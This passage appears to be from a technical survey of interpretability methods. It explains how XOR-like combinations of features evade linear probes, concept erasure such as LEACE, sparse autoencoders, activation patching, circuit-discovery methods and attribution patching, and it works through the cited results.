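The XOR direction raises accuracy on data like the training data, so an ordinary test set won't reveal the problem. Including both values of b in training solves it, because x is then uncorrelated with α and the weight on x drops to zero. But researchers can only vary the features they think of, and the model may represent thousands of others that are constant in the training data.

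When each of m constant features has its own XOR with a at strength κ, the margin after j of them change is 1 + (m − 2j)κ². If κ = 0.5 and m = 10, the margin starts at 3.5, falls by 0.5 with each change and reaches zero after seven changes. Many weak XOR directions could therefore produce the gradual decline that researchers usually see as test data become less like the training data. This calculation leaves out XORs of three or more features.

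Marks's results fit this account. A truth probe trained on the "Alice:" statements worked well on the "Bob:" statements, but one trained on affirmative statements transferred less well to negated ones. The XOR of truth and negation is the truth of the claim with any *not* removed. This is one of the two main directions in the model of Bürger and colleagues, so it should be strong. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the sum of the two directions, and on negated statements their contributions oppose each other.

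### Linear erasure

Concept erasure edits activations to remove information about a chosen feature z. Researchers use it to hide sensitive attributes such as gender and to test whether a model depends on a feature. *LEACE*, short for least-squares concept erasure, removes everything a linear classifier could use to predict z.

The method rests on a theorem that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess at predicting z, under any convex measure of error, if and only if the average activation vector is the same for every value of z. Replacing each activation vector with the average for its value of z can't increase a linear classifier's average error when the error measure is convex. If the averages are equal, this replacement makes all inputs identical, so the classifier can do no better than a constant guess. The averages are equal exactly when z has zero covariance with each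 entry of the activation vector.

LEACE finds the smallest edit that achieves this. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the direction along which they covary with z, and undoes the rescaling:

r′ = r − W⁺PW(r − E[r]).

Here W is the rescaling, W⁺ reverses it, and P projects onto the direction to remove. In a test on short biographies, the edit reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender to chance, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

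Now suppose the layer stores two fair bits, a and b, as r = r₀ + au + bv, and we use LEACE to erase y = a XOR b. Each class occupies two opposite corners of a parallelogram, so both classes have the same mean, r₀ + (u + v)/2. The covariance between r and y is therefore zero, so LEACE removes nothing, and a two-layer classifier can predict y perfectly both before and after.

If the bits are slightly biased, the result changes abruptly, because LEACE removes a whole direction however small the covariance is. The direction depends on which bits are biased.

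| How often the bits are 1 | Direction removed | Can a two-layer classifier still read y? |
|---|---|---|
| a 50%, b 50% | none | perfectly |
| a 60%, b 60% | a + b | perfectly |
| a 60%, b 50% | b | not at all |

In the second row, LEACE leaves a − b, which is 0 when the bits agree and 1 or −1 when they differ. In the third, y is associated only with b, so LEACE removes b and leaves a, which is independent of y. The same would happen if a equaled 1 in 50.1% of cases. These results assume exact averages and a layer that contains only the two bits. In a real layer with many other directions, a bias this small would be indistinguishable from sampling noise.

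*LEACE* also applies the method to every layer of a language model in turn. Erasing part-of-speech information this way raised the prediction error of LLaMA-7B from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions had no effect. This is good evidence that the model relies on that information. But XOR contradicts the paper's justification for such tests, which is that a model can use a concept only if its outputs have significant mutual information with that concept. A network that outputs a XOR b uses a, although its output is independent of a. Erasing a from the hidden layer would still reveal the dependence, because the network could no longer compute the answer.

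### Information that remains within groups

An erased feature z can also stay readable to someone who knows another feature w. In the earlier encryption example, no probe can read the message z from the encrypted bit alone, but anyone who also has the key w can calculate z exactly.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, found milder forms of this *conditional leakage* in real data. Hospitals may want to share numerical representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung, while hiding whether the patient has a chest tube, which would reveal past treatment. After LEACE, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, even though an attacker with only the erased vectors predicted it less well than the diagnosis alone would. The researchers also tested four vision models on 85 pairs of facial attributes, and such leakage persisted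 in all four.

Chance performance by a linear probe may mean very little. After LEACE is applied, an optimally trained linear probe is at chance by construction on the data used to fit LEACE, whatever information remains in the vectors.

Their alternative makes the averages equal within each value of w instead of overall. This works for y = a XOR b, where a and b are stored bits, but ordinary LEACE doesn't. Among inputs with a = 0, y equals b, so the averages differ by v. Among inputs with a = 1, they differ by −v, so removing v hides y. However, the researcher has to know to condition on a and have labels for it.

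When w and z are associated, one usually has to choose between the two kinds of erasure. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average vectors for w = 1 and w = 0, and suppose that within each value of w the average doesn't depend on z. Then

E[r | z = 1] − E[r | z = 0] = β(μ₁ − μ₀),

where β is the difference between the two z groups in how often w = 1. The right-hand side is zero only if w and z are unassociated or if the vectors have lost all linear information about w. For fair, independent bits β is zero, so the conflict doesn't arise.

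### Nonlinear erasure

The two classes of an XOR have the same average but different covariances. In plus/minus-one form, the product αβ is +1 whenever y = 0 and −1 whenever y = 1. A method that also removes quadratic information can therefore detect and erase the XOR. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) derives such a method, called QLEACE. It cannot erase the parity of three fair bits, because the two classes have the same averages and covariances and differ only in the product of all three variables. In general, removing all products of fewer than k variables leaves the parity of k fair bits intact.

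Quirke and Belrose used erasure to test whether networks can still learn to classify images without the simplest information. Linear erasure consistently slowed learning. QLEACE slowed learning in plain feedforward networks, but it can also add new higher-order information about the classes, which more sophisticated networks learned to use.

Other methods try to remove every kind of dependence at once. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) introduces LEOPARD, which projects the activations onto fewer dimensions so that the classes have matching distributions. Keeping fewer dimensions makes the concept harder to recover, and in some settings nonlinear probes fall to nearly random accuracy. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) remove the dependence gradually and track how much useful information is lost as they do so.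 According to *MANCE* (2026), their method maps the activations into a large set of nonlinear features and repeatedly removes the directions that best predict the concept.

In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an encoder that compresses the activations and a decoder that rebuilds them from the compressed version plus the concept. The training objective rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises any dependence between the compressed version and the concept. They prove that if the rebuilding is perfect and the dependence is zero, the compressed version keeps as much information as any representation independent of the concept can.

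Suppose a vector contains only two independent fair bits, a and b, and y is their XOR. By the theorem, a representation independent of y can keep at most H(a, b | y) = 1 of the 2 bits. It can't keep both features, because together they determine y. An encoder can reach the limit by keeping either feature and discarding the other. If it keeps a, for example, the decoder can use y to recover b as a XOR y.

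Simai and colleagues tested methods for hiding gender in representations of biographies while preserving profession. After they applied their method to BERT representations, classifiers trained on the results identified gender about 56% of the time, close to chance, and profession about 74% of the time. At the same level of gender accuracy, Obliviator kept profession accuracy at about 56%, or 61% when it used profession labels. With representations from DeepSeek-LLM-7B, their method kept profession accuracy at 76% with gender accuracy at about 57%, compared with profession accuracy of 50% to 70% for Obliviator.

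The proof describes an ideal solution and doesn't guarantee that training will find it. It also assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the concept, which is unlikely for gender and profession. These benchmarks also don't test a concept that exists only in a combination of features, since earlier linear methods could already detect and remove much of the gender information.

*LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without damaging the rest of the representation, unless we know in detail how the data was generated. One reason is that the activations could contain the concept in encrypted form. The newer results don't refute this, because researchers check erasure with trained probes. A probe trained to detect a ten-bit parity among thousands of activations would face the same search problem as any other network, and its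 accuracy could stay at chance even if the activations fully contained the parity.

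## Sparse autoencoders and features that act together

A probe needs labels, so it can only test for features and combinations that a researcher has already thought of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a long list of directions, called a *dictionary*, without labels, and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Researchers then work out what each direction represents. An SAE may find both inputs of an XOR without showing how the network combines them.

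### Encoder, decoder and sparsity penalty

An SAE has two parts. The *encoder* calculates how active each entry i is for an activation vector r:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·r + cᵢ),

where training sets the weights eᵢ and the constant cᵢ. The *decoder* multiplies each entry's direction wᵢ by its activation and adds the results to a constant vector m:

r̂ = m + Σ fᵢwᵢ.

Training minimises the average of

‖r − r̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

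over many activation vectors. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the *sparsity penalty*, which pushes most activations to zero, and λ sets its weight. Training usually keeps every wᵢ at length 1, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty with long directions and tiny activations. Other designs replace the penalty with a hard limit. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

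Leask, Bussmann and colleagues trained eight SAEs on 768-number activation vectors from the language model GPT-2 Small for *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). The SAEs' dictionaries had 768 to 98,304 entries, but on average only 35 to 44 were active at once.

### A complete dictionary without the rule

Suppose a layer stores two fair bits, a and b, as r = r₀ + au + bv, where u and v are perpendicular unit vectors. Two dictionary entries are enough for a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct r perfectly, because with m = r₀, w₁ = u and w₂ = v, the encoder can give f₁ = a and f₂ = b.

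If the next layer computes a XOR b, for example with the two ReLU units described earlier, the answer is independent of each entry on its own. The dictionary would be the same if that layer computed AND or added the two bits. Even a complete list of a layer's features therefore doesn't explain the answer without the rule that combines them.

Researchers usually label an entry by collecting the texts that activate it most and describing what they have in common, which doesn't reveal this rule. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, object that such labels are correlational and don't show what the entry does in the model's computation. They compare each entry's direction with the weights that act on it, such as those that turn activations into scores for output tokens. By their criteria, about a quarter of the entries in two Gemma 2 models promoted a coherent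 group of tokens, though this share depends on their cut-offs. In the XOR network, even an entry's effect on the output can be positive or negative, depending on the other bit.

Sometimes even knowing which entries are active is not enough. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* (2026) examines a small transformer that stores the order of two tokens in the relative sizes of its features. SAEs trained on it learned entries whose activation values, not just whether they are active, correspond to different orders.

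If the layer also has a separate direction for the XOR, an SAE can give it an entry of its own. That entry provides the full bit of information about the answer, and a researcher who screens entries one at a time will find it. But a weak XOR direction may not get an entry. Take a dictionary with perpendicular directions for a, b and their XOR, and let κ be the strength of the XOR in the activations. When the XOR is 1, the part of the loss that depends on its entry is

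(κ − f)² + λf,

which is smallest at f = κ − λ/2, or at f = 0 if κ is less than λ/2. With λ = 0.2, an XOR direction of strength 0.1 or less stays out of the dictionary, even though a linear probe could read it if there were little noise. In Marks's experiment with LLaMA-2-13B, the XOR of name and negation was much less prominent than either feature, so an SAE could plausibly miss an XOR that a probe reads almost perfectly.

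### Why sparsity favours whole combinations

When more entries are available, the two-entry dictionary no longer has the lowest penalty. Suppose the decoder's constant m is at the centre of the square formed by the four cases. One dictionary has entries for "a on", "a off", "b on" and "b off", and each input activates two of them, each with a value of 0.5. Another has one entry for each corner of the square, and each input activates only its own corner's entry, with a value of √0.5 ≈ 0.71. Both dictionaries reconstruct every case perfectly, but the second has a lower penalty.

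| Dictionary | Active entries per input | Sum of activations | Information from one entry about a XOR b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a on, a off, b on, b off | 2 | 1 | 0 bits |
| one entry per combination | 1 | 0.71 | 0.31 bits |

In the second dictionary, every entry is informative about the XOR. If the entry for "a on, b off" is active, the XOR is 1, and if it is inactive, the XOR is 1 only a third of the time. Adding this entry to the one for "a off, b on" gives the XOR, up to a scale factor.

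However, the layer itself still stores only a and b. The SAE's encoder combines them, just as a probe with two hidden units can. An entry that predicts the answer therefore does not prove that the network has combined the features by that layer.

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) saw this preference for combinations in small experiments and treated it as a defect. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, they used two sets of two features, and each input contained one feature from each set. They trained a small network to compress these inputs into two dimensions, where it stored the two members of each set in opposite directions. They then trained SAEs on the compressed vectors. In the first version, where the two active features always had equal strength, one of five SAEs found at least one original feature, and the other four found only combinations. The preference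 was stronger when the two strengths varied independently.

Anders and colleagues then let three quarters of the inputs contain only one feature. More SAEs found the original features, but no training settings made them do so reliably. Adding a penalty on overlapping directions didn't help, because the four combinations are as far apart as the four original features.

Two readers questioned whether this was a failure. One comment on the post points out that the data in the first version lie entirely on the diagonals of a square, so the combinations are the natural directions. It also compares the sparsity penalty for each solution. For features of strength A, the activations add up to 2A with separate entries and √2 A with combined ones, the same ratio as in the table above. Anders agreed that the "true" features in that version were not the ones he had intended. An SAE is trained only on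 the activation vectors, and nothing in them identifies the original features as more basic.

An SAE's preference for learning combinations over separate features should weaken as the number of combinations grows. Two sets of N features have 2N members but N² combinations, and Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to recover the separate features once each combination is rare. In a parity task, ten bits have 1,024 combinations, 512 of them with odd parity, and a dictionary entry for one combination would provide only about 0.001 bits of information about the parity.

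### Composed entries in GPT-2

Leask and colleagues looked for combined entries in real language models. They illustrate the idea with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary may have six entries, one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have an entry for each of the nine combinations, so each input activates only one.

They first compared dictionaries by inserting entries from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Entries unlike any in the smaller SAE usually reduced its reconstruction error, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Other entries resembled existing ones, and some resembled several at once, as an entry combining them would.

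To break such entries into parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions in one GPT-2 dictionary. This *meta-SAE* had 2,304 entries and described each direction with about four of them. The direction for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with E. They also gave another language model descriptions of an entry's parts and asked it to pick the matching entry from five options. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

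The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the directions. If every combined entry were a sum of simpler ones, as u + v is for two bits, a well-fitted meta-SAE should explain nearly all of it. The remaining 45% may be specific to the combinations, like the vector d that makes a XOR b linearly readable, or four parts may be too few for a good fit.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of basic features, and they advise choosing a size to suit the task. Their evidence comes from two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. For the same network, dictionary size can determine whether any single dictionary entry is informative about the answer to an XOR.

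### PolySAE and a decoder with products

An SAE could also keep separate entries and describe their combination explicitly. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, leave the encoder as it is and add products of activations to the decoder:

r̂ = m + Σ fᵢwᵢ + λ₂ Σ fᵢfⱼwᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σ fᵢfⱼfₖwᵢⱼₖ.

The sums run over single entries, pairs and triples, and the model learns λ₂ and λ₃ during training. If both are zero, the result is an ordinary SAE. The paper's main example is the token "Starbucks", which activates an entry for stars and another for coffee. An ordinary decoder can only add the two directions, but PolySAE can also add a third direction that appears only when both entries are active.

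A dictionary of 16,384 entries has about 134 million pairs, far too many to give each its own direction. PolySAE therefore computes a small set of weighted sums of the activations, typically 64, and squares them. The square of each sum, (Σ uᵢfᵢ)², contains the term 2uᵢuⱼfᵢfⱼ for every pair, so the 64 squares cover all the pairs. The extra terms add about 3% to the parameter count for GPT-2 Small, but the products can change the reconstruction along at most 64 directions, which all pairs share.

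This decoder matches the earlier formula for two bits, r = r₀ + au + bv + abd. An additive decoder needs a third entry to reconstruct d, while PolySAE needs only two entries and their product. But PolySAE describes a combination only if the layer already represents one. If d is zero and the next layer computes the XOR, the product term has nothing to reconstruct, and PolySAE learns the same two entries as an ordinary SAE.

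Koromilas and colleagues trained both kinds of SAE on four language models, using three methods of enforcing sparsity. They then tested how well a single entry could classify texts by features such as language, topic or sentiment. The table gives the F1 score averaged over six datasets and the three sparsity methods. F1 accounts for both false alarms and missed cases, and a perfect score is 100.

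| Model | Ordinary SAE | PolySAE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 66.2 | 77.9 |
| Pythia-410M | 66.8 | 76.3 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 68.3 | 76.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.5 | 67.8 |

The average gain was about 8 points. It was smallest on Gemma-2-2B, the largest model, where it was only 0.7 points with TopK sparsity. When the classifier could use five entries instead of one, the average gain fell to about 5.5 points, and the ordinary TopK SAE was 7 points ahead on Gemma-2-2B.

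These scores are good evidence that PolySAE learns more useful single entries, but weak evidence about combinations. The test picks the entry whose average activation differs most between the two classes. For the XOR of two stored bits, that difference is zero for both entries, so including them in a dictionary cannot improve its score. Reconstruction error is a more direct check, because a decoder with optional products can always do at least as well as one without them. But PolySAE's error was lower in only three of the twelve comparisons and higher in seven, although all the differences were small. If products accounted for much of what additive decoders miss, the error should have fallen more consistently.

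In GPT-2 Small, the strength of the interaction between two entries was almost unrelated to how often they were active together (correlation 0.06), while the covariance between entries in an ordinary SAE closely followed that frequency (0.82). The product terms therefore do not merely count co-occurrences, but random interaction weights would also have a correlation near zero. A language model rated 8,550 of 70,000 sampled pairs (about 12%) as clearly matching the combined meaning of their two entries.

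Koromilas and colleagues also steered GPT-2 Small towards 27 combined concepts, such as the Keystone pipeline from "Canada" and "oil". For 21 of them, PolySAE directions made the intended word more likely than ordinary SAE directions did. They steered by adding the directions of the two entries, without the product term, so the experiment supports the quality of PolySAE's single directions but doesn't test its interactions.

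### How well the effects of entries add up

A sparse autoencoder's decoder adds feature directions together, but their effects on the model's output may not add, because the later layers are nonlinear. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how close to additive these effects are. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features and removed the contributions of random subsets of them from the activation vector, leaving everything else in place. They then let the model continue and recorded a number g(S), where S is the set of features that remained. This number could be, for example, the difference between the model's scores for two answers.

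An additive model predicts this number from a constant and one effect per entry:

g(S) ≈ θ₀ + Σ θᵢ, summed over the entries i in S.

The *additivity residual*, SAR₁, is the share of the variance in g that the best additive model leaves unexplained. SAR₂ is the share that remains unexplained after adding a term for every pair. If the rest of the network were linear plus a constant, SAR₁ would be zero.

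When both bits are on in the two-entry network, XOR outputs 0 with both entries present, 1 with only one removed, and 0 with both removed. The best additive model is the constant 0.5, so SAR₁ is at its maximum of 1. For AND, SAR₁ is 1/3, the share of the variance that the product accounted for in the earlier expansion. SAR₂ is at its minimum of 0 for both functions.

Ma and colleagues studied three models (Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B) and six behaviours, including subject–verb agreement, recalling facts and comparing numbers. Across the 18 combinations of model and behaviour, the median SAR₁ ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so adding up the effects of single entries explained about 92% to 98% of the variance. This strongly supports treating SAE entries as separate parts in these cases.

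Part of this could be due to the network rather than the SAE, because any small set of changes may have nearly additive effects. To check, they randomly rotated the 16 contributions into 16 new ones that spanned the same space and had the same total. The SAE contributions had a lower median residual than the rotated ones in all 18 settings. The table gives examples from this comparison, which used 100 prompts per setting instead of 1,000.

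| Setting | SAE entries | Random rotations |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, subject–verb agreement | 0.022 | 0.120 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, comparing numbers | 0.063 | 0.178 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, gendered pronouns | 0.109 | 0.149 |
| Mistral-7B, comparing numbers | 0.065 | 0.066 |

The SAE directions are clearly better than arbitrary ones in most settings, though the two are nearly equal in the last row. Even the rotated contributions left at most 18% of the variance unexplained. Most of the additivity therefore comes from the later layers responding almost linearly, and the SAE increases it further.

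Adding terms for pairs of entries explained much of what was left. It raised the average rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs from 0.978 to 0.996 on subsets that the models had not been fitted to, and the correlation rose in all 18 settings. Adding the same number of randomly chosen three-way terms helped less. Across six SAEs for Gemma-3 1B, reconstruction error was almost unrelated to how often additive predictions got the direction of a change wrong, while SAR₁ was moderately related to it.

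Effects were less additive in earlier layers. On factual recall, SAR₁ fell from 0.27 at layer 8 to 0.06 at layer 24 in Mistral-7B, and from 0.28 at layer 8 to 0.09 at layer 27 in Llama-3.1 8B. It fell with depth in eight of nine comparisons. It fell just as often for the rotations, so part of the trend reflects the shorter path from later layers to the output rather than better SAE entries.

The effects of adding directions from outside were much less predictable than those of removing directions already present. Ma and colleagues took 16 published directions for steering Llama-3.1 8B and measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 exam questions under 1,024 combinations of these directions. The additive model left 64% of the variance unexplained, so testing each direction separately would have predicted the effects of the combinations poorly. Including pairwise terms reduced the unexplained variance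 to 39%.

A low SAR₁ does not rule out an XOR. The additive model is fitted separately to each prompt, so an entry can have different effects in different prompts without raising the residual. Suppose a network computes a XOR b, and the 16 entries that Ma and colleagues vary include the one for a but not the one for b. Since b stays fixed within each prompt, the response is perfectly additive and SAR₁ is zero, even though the effect of a has opposite signs in prompts where b is on and prompts where b is off. SAR₁ is also zero if b is off in a prompt, because there is then nothing to remove. To detect the XOR, a researcher would have to compare an entry's fitted effects between prompts, or choose prompts in which both features are active and vary both.

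### Features that need more than one dimension

Some features can't be represented by a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) calls a feature with several dimensions *reducible* if it can be rotated and shifted so that it splits into parts that are either statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or never active together, like separate directions for different dog breeds. A feature that splits in neither way is *irreducible*.

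Their main example is the day of the week. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the seven days lie in order around a circle. Knowing a day's horizontal position on the circle narrows down its vertical position, however one rotates the axes. In GPT-2, the two coordinates share at least about 0.95 bits of information at any rotation.

Ordinary SAEs tend to represent such a circle with many entries that have similar directions, each covering part of the circle. With only two entries, a position on the circle would usually need both at once, which the sparsity penalty discourages. To search for irreducible features, Engels and colleagues grouped dictionary entries with similar directions, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time and tested whether the result could be split. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the ones for days, months and years all ranked in the top 28 on this test. Engels and colleagues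 found few other groups with a clear interpretation, and they don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

Irreducibility differs from XOR-type dependence. Two fair bits on perpendicular directions form a reducible feature because they are independent, yet their XOR depends on both. If the layer also stores the XOR along a third direction, the four cases become the corners of a tetrahedron. This is also reducible, because each corner can be described by its own part, and no two of these parts are ever active together. A search for irreducible features would therefore miss both arrangements.

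The two properties can also occur in the same task. Engels and colleagues asked models questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?", using every starting day and every number of days from one to seven. Over these 49 questions, the correct answer is independent of each input alone, but the two inputs together determine it. The task is addition modulo 7, just as XOR is addition modulo 2. The model stores one of the two inputs on the circle, while the higher-order dependence lies in the addition.

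Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. Changing the day's position on the circle in their early layers shifted the answers almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation vector for the day, so both models use the circle. GPT-2 also has a circle for the days, but it answered only 8 questions correctly, about as many as it would by guessing.

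## Changing the network's internal features to see what the answer depends on

A dictionary of features is only a list of candidates. To find out which of them an answer depends on, a researcher can change a feature inside the network while it runs and watch the output. *Ablation* removes a component's contribution or replaces it with a fixed or random value. *Activation patching* replaces it with the value the component had on another input:

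1. Run the network on a source input and save its activations.
2. Run it on a second input, but overwrite the chosen activation with the saved one.
3. Compare the output with that of an unaltered run on the second input.

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) generally recommend patching an activation over setting it to zero, because patching is more precise. Setting an activation to zero removes all the information it contains, such as the sentence's language and the landmark it mentions. Copying the activation from a run on "The Louvre is in" to a run on "The Colosseum is in" changes the landmark but not the language.

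### Patching XOR

Suppose a network computes y = a XOR b from two fair bits that it stores in separate components. If we replace a with a random bit, the answer is right only when the random bit equals a, which happens half the time, so accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. The same is true for b. Ablating either bit alone therefore shows that the answer depends on it, even though neither bit is correlated with the answer.

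The result depends on the replacement value. If a is always 0, the network outputs b, which is also right half the time. If a is always 0.5, its average, both of the two-unit XOR networks described earlier output 0.5 for every input, which they never do in normal use. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites an argument against using zeros and averages because they can take a model too far from activations that actually occur.

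Copying a from a run where a has the opposite value and b is the same always flips the answer. The output rises by 1 when y was 0 and falls by 1 when y was 1, so the average effect is zero. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define a component's contribution as the absolute value of its average effect. By this definition, a's contribution is zero if the effect is the change in the score for "1", even though changing a flips every answer. Their fast estimate of the contribution takes absolute values before averaging, to reduce this cancellation. Measuring the score of the original correct answer also avoids the cancellation, because that score falls every time.

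If a patch copies both a and b from a run where both have the opposite value, the answer doesn't change. For example, "The city of Oslo is in Norway" and "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela" are both true. Replacing a whole layer's activations for one sentence with those for the other leaves the answer unchanged, even though the layer contains everything the answer depends on. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large pieces of the network and then moving to smaller ones, but a researcher who did this with these two sentences might stop too early.

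Choosing two inputs with different answers prevents this false negative but creates another. Two inputs to an XOR have different answers only if they differ in exactly one bit. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching finds only components that deal with the difference between the two inputs. Such a pair can therefore reveal the role of a or b, but never both. A researcher needs at least two pairs, or one pair that differs in both bits, with each component patched separately.

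### Redundant copies

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions of patching. *Noising* copies activations from a corrupted run into a clean run to see what breaks the behaviour. *Denoising* copies activations from a clean run into a corrupted run to see what restores it. They compare the two on AND and OR gates, and the table adds a sum and XOR. Both inputs are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and each entry is the change in output.

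| Gate | Noise one input | Noise both | Denoise one input | Denoise both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| OR | 0 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Sum | −1 | −2 | +1 | +2 |
| XOR | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |

If a network has two copies of a feature and either one is enough to produce the answer, the copies behave like the inputs of an OR gate. Each copy is highly informative about the answer, but removing one changes nothing. Only removing both shows that the network needs the feature. Redundancy therefore causes the opposite error to XOR, because correlating each feature with the answer finds the copies, while ablating one feature at a time misses them.

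Language models contain partial redundancy of this kind. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studied GPT-2 small on *indirect object identification* (IOI), which means completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads, the primary name movers, normally copy the right name to the output, and backup heads take over when they fail. The model's preference for the right name was initially 2.57, and removing the three primary heads lowered it by only 0.28. Removing all eleven primary and backup heads together lowered it by 1.30, although the effects of removing them one at a time add up to only 0.67.

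The word "redundancy" can also mean the reverse pattern. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports that, for 20 pairs of related features in a model trained on gene activity, removing both features always had less effect than the sum of the separate effects. The median ratio of the joint effect to the sum was 0.74. The paper calls this redundancy and reports no synergy. But noising both inputs of an AND or an XOR also has less effect than the sum of the separate effects, while removing a head together with its backup has more. Joint ablation measures how a model's responses combine, so the ratio alone can't show whether two features carry the same information.

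### Circuit discovery on planted gates

Circuit-discovery methods search for a small set of components and connections that produces a behaviour, called a *circuit*. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, tested three such methods on a model with known gates. They built a one-layer transformer with two attention heads that each output a constant, followed by a function that combines the outputs as an AND, an OR or a sum (which they call an ADDER). For example, if each head outputs 1 and x is the sum of the two outputs, ReLU(x − 1) gives AND.

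ACDC removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output enough. EAP ranks connections by a gradient estimate of their effect. EdgePruning learns which connections to keep by balancing accuracy against circuit size. The table shows how many of the two heads each method found.

| Method | AND, noising | OR, noising | AND, denoising | OR, denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
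| ACDC | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| EAP | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| EdgePruning | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

All three methods found both heads of the sum with either noising or denoising. In the OR gate under noising, ACDC removes whichever head it tests first, because the other still works, and then has to keep the remaining one. Chen and colleagues therefore combine noising and denoising, labeling a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do.

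They didn't plant an XOR gate, although it would have been easy to add: ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1) outputs 1 when exactly one head is active. Changing one input of an XOR has an effect in both directions, so their rule would wrongly label its connections ADDER. Removing both connections would reveal the mistake, because this doubles the effect in a sum and cancels it in an XOR. EdgePruning could fail in another way. The XOR gate outputs 0 whether both heads are active or both are removed, so the smallest circuit that reproduces its output with both active is empty.

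Chen and colleagues claim that combinations of AND, OR and ADDER gates can represent any circuit. This holds for XOR only if connections can have negative weights, since

a XOR b = (a OR b) − (a AND b).

With positive weights, switching on an input to one of these gates never lowers its output, so no combination of them can compute XOR. In the GPT-2 small results, ADDER gates contributed most to the output on three language tasks, but some of those connections could belong to XOR-like combinations.

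*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) lists larger test sets with known circuits, such as Tracr, which compiles written programs into transformers, and InterpBench, which supplies partly synthetic models with specified circuits. It also examines whether the scores researchers use to compare circuits can rank the worse of two equally sized circuits higher. An XOR gate would be a hard case for such scores, because a circuit without either input still gives the right output in some cases.

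### Gradient estimates of patching

Patching every component separately is expensive. Kramár and colleagues calculate that Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, and each would need its own run. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects for one pair of inputs from two forward passes and one backward pass. If a patch changes an activation by δ and M is the measured output, the estimate is

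effect ≈ (gradient of M) · δ.

This treats the rest of the network as a straight line. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as

error = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder,

where H, the *Hessian*, contains the second derivatives of M. It measures how quickly the gradient itself changes as the activation changes.

For XOR written as a + b − 2ab, the estimate for one bit is exact because the formula is linear in each bit separately. At (0, 0), the gradient is 1 for both a and b, and switching on either bit alone raises the output by 1. But the two estimates add up to 2, while switching on both bits leaves the output unchanged. The missing −2 comes from the part of H that involves both bits.

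Even the single estimates fail if the network turns its score into a confident probability. Suppose

M = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(x − 0.5))), with x = a + b − 2ab.

At (0, 0), M is 0.007, and switching a on raises it to 0.993. M is almost flat at (0, 0), so attribution patching estimates a change of 0.07 instead of 0.99. Adding the second-order term ½ δᵀHδ improves the estimate to 0.39. Splitting the patch into five equal steps and adding this correction at each step gives 0.99. If M were the score before its conversion to a probability, attribution patching would be exact without the correction.

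Zhang and Wang tested both corrections on real models. The table gives the average error for the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |

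The single correction made the estimates for Pythia worse because the patches were so large that the correction overshot. Such errors can cause real components to be left out of a circuit. In GPT-2, one attention head had the seventh-largest effect on IOI, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. An earlier paper, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), compared estimated and true effects for individual connections and found only a weak relation (R² = 0.27).

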